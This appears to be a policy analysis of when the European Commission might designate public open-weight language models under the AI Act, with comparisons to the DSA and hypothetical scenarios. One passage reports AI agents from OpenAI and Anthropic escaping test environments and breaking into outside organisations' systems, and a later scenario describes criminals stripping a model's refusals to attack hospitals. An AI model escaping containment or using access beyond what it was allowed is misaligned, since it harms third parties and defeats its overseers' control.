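The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediary services, has a much simpler test for size. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because its declared average monthly users in the EU exceeded 45 million (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, calls this "a fairly simple calculation". ChatGPT's reported total was about 159 million, three and a half times the threshold. The games platform Roblox, designated on the same day, was only 1.6 million above the threshold, according to PPC Land, but falls into the same class.

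| | Digital Services Act | Annex XIII, criteria (f) and (g) |
|---|---|---|
| What the law classifies | A service | A model |
| Figure | 45 million average monthly active users in the EU | 10,000 registered business users in the EU; no figure for end-users |
| Who supplies the number | The service's operator | Not specified |
| Effect of reaching the figure | The service qualifies for designation | A presumption on one of seven criteria |

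The Commission knew how many users ChatGPT had because online platforms and search engines of every size must publish their user numbers and update them at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *DSA* page. No such duty exists for AI models. The figure of 45 million is also more stable than the standard "equivalent to the most advanced models", whose meaning changes every few months. Under Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission adjusts the figure only when the EU's population has changed by at least 5%.

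Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can designate a service because of its size alone, and the operator must then assess the risks. The AI Act requires the Commission to show that a model poses systemic risk before designating it, by weighing the number of users together with the model's capabilities, data and training compute.

Even with a fixed user threshold, the Commission first had to decide that ChatGPT was a search engine, although it mostly writes answers instead of listing websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the declared figure of 159.1 million covers only people who use the search function. They consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

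The resulting duties also relate more closely to the harms that Röttger and colleagues describe. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with rules that require it, among other things, to assess the service's effects on elections, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being. Outside researchers can also apply for data to study such risks, which would help establish whether a chatbot shifts opinion.

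The Digital Services Act could apply to a service built on a public model, but it would not solve the counting problem. If Public AI ran a search service on Apertus with 45 million monthly users in the EU, the Commission could designate that service, and the duties would fall on Public AI, not on the Swiss institutes. If the same 45 million people used Apertus through a thousand services, a service would qualify only if it reached the threshold by itself.

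## Would the Commission ever use this power on a public model?

The Commission is unlikely to designate any of today's public models. It has not publicly confirmed designating any model, and since its enforcement powers began in August 2026 it has concentrated on the leading companies. The most likely exception would be a future public model that independent tests showed to match the leading models in a dangerous ability.

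### The record so far

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Some models must have the status anyway, because the Act presumes it for any model above 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office seems to know which ones they are. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

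The Commission has not named the recipients. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how they protect their models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

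None of the five public projects is known to have received a request. Apertus has a published summary, Prelude was not out yet, and the providers of ALIA-40b and GPT-SW3 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent further requests in October, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software and hacked Hugging Face, which also distributes the public models. An Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

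The scientific panel contributed questions to the October requests. They covered every case of a model breaching containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed since (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

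Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has not yet tested that argument in a formal case.

### Priorities and staff

The AI Office's early work has mostly concerned dangerous capabilities. At its November meeting, the scientific panel discussed evaluations, cyber risk, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, and a group of risks that includes harmful manipulation. Only that last group is closely related to the gradual harms that a widely used but mediocre model might cause. The AI Office has also been looking for experts to advise on testing models that already have systemic-risk status, according to the European Commission's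 *Call for participants*.

The Commission "de-prioritized" developing more detailed criteria for designation in 2026, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The document was about further legislation, so the Commission can still designate a model under Annex XIII as it stands, but without those criteria. The document gives little reason to think that the Commission was preparing to use the power often.

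The AI Office is also short of staff. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan puts the number of staff in the unit responsible for evaluations at 36. Carey counted around 25 models above the threshold in 2025, so a unit of 40 would have fewer than two people per model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

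### Why designation is unlikely

The Commission would probably not use this power on a public model, mainly because the evidence of advanced capabilities is weak. Apertus 1.5 70B scores far below Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model that anyone can download and that is not at the frontier either. Commercial models below the threshold would be stronger candidates, and the Commission would have to explain why it had chosen a university's model over them.

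A designation would also take a lot of work. The AI Office would have to test the model against the leading ones, give the provider a hearing, write a decision that could withstand a court challenge, and then supervise compliance. The unit has about 40 people, so this would probably take staff away from the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, where the possible harm is much greater.

The Commission also has a legal reason to choose its first case carefully. No court has ruled on what "capabilities or an impact" means in Article 51, and a defeat over a weak public model could limit the Commission's power over a more dangerous one later. A university that depends on EU grants might hesitate to sue the Commission, but its government could sue instead. Member states can challenge an EU decision without showing that it affects them directly, so Spain could contest a designation of ALIA.

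The Commission also has its own interest in these projects, since it co-funds OpenEuroLLM and has supported EuroLLM through Horizon Europe. Designation would make both more expensive. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the law as part of a wider package that includes AI Factories, which support AI developers. Virkkunen promised both at her confirmation hearing, according to the European Parliament's *Hearing of Executive Vice-President-designate Henna Virkkunen*. The remit of the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, covers "innovation and adoption" as well as model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

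There is no evidence that this dual role has influenced an enforcement decision. But if the Commission held back, nobody else could act, because the AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The conflict of interest would be strongest for the EU LLM, which the Commission is building itself. It is weakest for Apertus, the public model closest to the threshold, because Swiss institutions built it with Swiss research money.

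### Why it could still happen

If the Commission designated a company's small model because of its test results, it would need a good reason to spare a public model with the same results. Public funding would not be a good reason, since it doesn't change what the model can do.

The pressure to treat public and commercial models alike would be more political than legal. A company could not normally escape designation by showing that the Commission had wrongly failed to designate someone else's model, because EU courts do not extend an unlawful favour to others. But the Commission would find it harder to defend its enforcement against American companies if it seemed to be protecting European projects. For now, equal treatment would mean leaving the public models undesignated, because the Commission is not known to have designated more capable models below the threshold either.

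A qualified alert from the scientific panel would be harder to set aside. The 60 experts serve in a personal capacity, and most are academics. They include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-authored the proposed test for high-impact capabilities. According to the European Commission, the panel's expertise also covers measuring compute. The Commission could decline to designate the model after an alert, but it would have to disregard a majority of the experts it had picked itself. Some of them may know the developers of public models personally, since European AI research is a fairly small field, but they have to publish declarations of interest.

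This route is new. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission had planned to rely on qualified alerts during the year before its own powers began. But it appointed the experts only on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so the panel existed for only the last two months before those powers began. The Commission's account of the November meeting does not mention any alerts.

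The third argument for designation is that nobody can withdraw a model's parameters once they are published. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its provider can add filters or switch it off. With an open model, people make more copies each month the Commission waits, so it has a reason to act on less evidence than it would otherwise want.

This is a better argument for testing a model before release than for designating it afterwards, when copies exist. The dispute over the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents could therefore matter to public projects. If the exemption for research and testing is as broad as some lawyers say, the Commission may have little power over an open model below the threshold while it could still prevent the release. Some of the Act's duties clearly can apply before release, since a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model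 will cross 10^25 FLOP, which may be well before the model is released.

### What the AI Office could do instead

The Commission has several milder options, and some of them would work earlier than designation.

| Measure | What it could achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents | Unpublished test results, compute records and user numbers | An open-source provider may have little formal documentation |
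| Evaluate the model | Direct evidence of its capabilities | Takes scarce staff time |
| Invite the provider to follow the Code of Practice's safety chapter | Risk assessment and testing of later versions | The provider can refuse |
| Request risk mitigation | Changes to the official release and hosted services | Does not change existing copies |
| Make safety tests a condition of EU grants | Testing before release | Works only for projects the EU funds |

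The Commission would probably start by requesting documents. Public projects publish much more than companies do, and the Apertus team already shares its safety review on request, so an email might be enough. According to Euractiv, if a provider ignored a formal request, the Commission could repeat it and then fine the provider for not answering.

The AI Office could also download a public model and test it. This would let the Office practise its methods using few resources, and the results would show how far the model was from the frontier. If they were reassuring, the Office could decide not to investigate further.

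The Code of Practice's safety chapter is meant for providers of models with systemic risk, but other providers can follow it voluntarily. The Apertus developers already do part of this, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. They would mainly have to set out in advance which results would stop a release, and publish more of their findings. A provider might worry that following the chapter would look like admitting that its model poses systemic risk, but the Commission could state in writing that it would not treat it that way.

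Under Article 93, the Commission may also ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. The article does not expressly limit this to designated models, so the Commission might get the change it wanted, such as a corrected version, without designating the model. The provider could still object that the AI Office had no right to carry out the evaluation, because Article 92 is unclear about models without systemic-risk status.

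Grant conditions may be the most practical of these measures for OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM. The Commission could require tests for dangerous capabilities before each release and pay for them in the same grant. That would avoid most of the legal problems, though it would not work for Apertus.

Designation is harder to justify as proportionate because the Commission does not appear to have tried any of these milder measures on a public model.

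### What designation would cost a university consortium

The largest cost would probably be staff. Universities have people who can evaluate a language model, but fewer who can run a permanent system for assessing risks and reporting incidents. The provider would also lose the open-source exemptions. All the duties would start at once, but a university may take months to hire anyone.

For illustration, five specialists at €100,000 a year each would cost €500,000 a year, only 1.3% of OpenEuroLLM's total budget of €37.4 million. But the project ends in January 2028, and the duties would continue for as long as the model was on the market. Charles University, as coordinator, could then have a legal duty and no project money to pay for it. The 20 members would be wise to agree beforehand who would do the work.

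Fines are a more serious threat to a university than the usual figure of 3% of turnover suggests. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For any provider with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million, which is 40% of OpenEuroLLM's budget. The Commission would be very unlikely to impose the maximum on a university that was trying to comply, but the possibility could make a cautious legal department oppose an open release.

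The effect of designation on later projects could be worse than its direct cost. If developers expected successful models to be designated, they might release only small models or not publish the parameters. Outside researchers would then lose access to some of the few large models whose training data and methods are public.

### What it could achieve for a model already downloaded

Designation would have little effect on existing copies, because the developers cannot change or delete them. A firm that runs its own copy might never hear of the decision.

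Replacing the official files with a safer version would still change what many new users get, because people download the small Apertus chat model so often. Large hosts such as Public AI would probably switch too. Someone who wanted the old version for an attack could find it elsewhere, so the replacement would work better against accidental harm, such as harm from a tendency to write insecure code, than against deliberate misuse.

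Most of the benefit of designating Apertus 1.5 would come with its next version. The Commission counts later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the designation should also cover an update that starts from Apertus 1.5's parameters. The developers would have to assess the risks before releasing that update, when they could still hold it back. A model trained from scratch would need a new decision.

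### A public model with near-frontier results on little compute

Suppose a public consortium trains a 32-billion-parameter model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 30% of the threshold. The consortium uses reasoning generated by a much stronger model as training data, along with a lot of reinforcement learning. The result matches the leading models at finding and exploiting security flaws in software.

If independent tests confirmed the result, the Commission would probably designate this model. Cyber risk is one of the panel's first subjects, its alert could describe a concrete danger, and the model's low compute would not rule out designation. The Commission would look inconsistent if it investigated American companies over hacking by their agents while ignoring a model with similar abilities that anyone could download.

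Time would be the main obstacle, because the Commission has to compare the model with whichever models lead when it makes its decision. If testing and the hearing took six months, the leading companies might have moved well ahead. The provider could then argue that its model was no longer equivalent to theirs, even though it would be no less dangerous. To avoid this, the AI Office would have to start testing within weeks of the release.

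The result would also be different if several other open models had the same ability, because the Commission would find it hard to defend designating only the public one and would have to consider them all. If the near-frontier results were in translation or general knowledge, there would be no obvious systemic risk, and the Commission would be unlikely to designate the model.

### A model used throughout public administration

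In this case, an EU government uses a public model in all its ministries to summarise files, draft letters and help officials assess benefit claims. The model is no better than today's public models. Officials then discover that it has been misreading a common type of document and that thousands of people have received wrong decisions.

The Commission would be very unlikely to designate the model. The harm is serious, but it comes from how one government used the model, and that government can fix it by changing the procedure or having officials check the results. Testing the model for knowledge of weapons or protecting its parameters would not help the people affected. The Commission would also struggle to show a systemic risk to the whole EU.

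The rules for high-risk AI systems fit this case much better, but they don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the Commission's July 2026 announcement. Until then, someone might urge the Commission to use designation instead, but it would be a poor substitute because the additional duties would fall on the model's developers, not the ministries.

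Even if many governments relied on the same model and could not replace it quickly, the Commission would probably first ask the developers to fix the fault and warn those governments.

### A public model tied to a serious incident

Finally, suppose criminals remove the refusals from a public model, connect it to hacking tools and use it to shut down hospitals in three EU countries.

The AI Office might not hear about the model's role from its developers. Article 55 requires only providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the developers of an open model may not know about the attack. The information could instead come from the police, the press or a company that builds on the model. The AI Office has a reporting channel for such companies, but that channel is for suspected breaches of the Act, and the developers may not have committed one.

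The Commission would almost certainly send formal requests for information, given how its AI Office responded to the laboratory incidents. The research exemption would be less of an obstacle than in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, because the attack happened after release. But the Commission might move just as slowly. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, and the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's answers in December.

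Designation should depend on how much the model contributed to the attack. An incident is not one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII, but it can be evidence about capabilities such as autonomy and tool use. Investigators could repeat the attack in a closed test environment with the public model and with other open models. The case for designation would be strong if only the public model succeeded, but if several others did equally well, the incident would be better evidence about the criminals and their tools than about this model.

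With today's public models, the first result is much more likely, because better open models are freely available. The Commission would be under great pressure to act, especially if it had co-funded the model, and the panel might well send an alert. But designation would be less likely than a formal evaluation followed by a request for a safer version.
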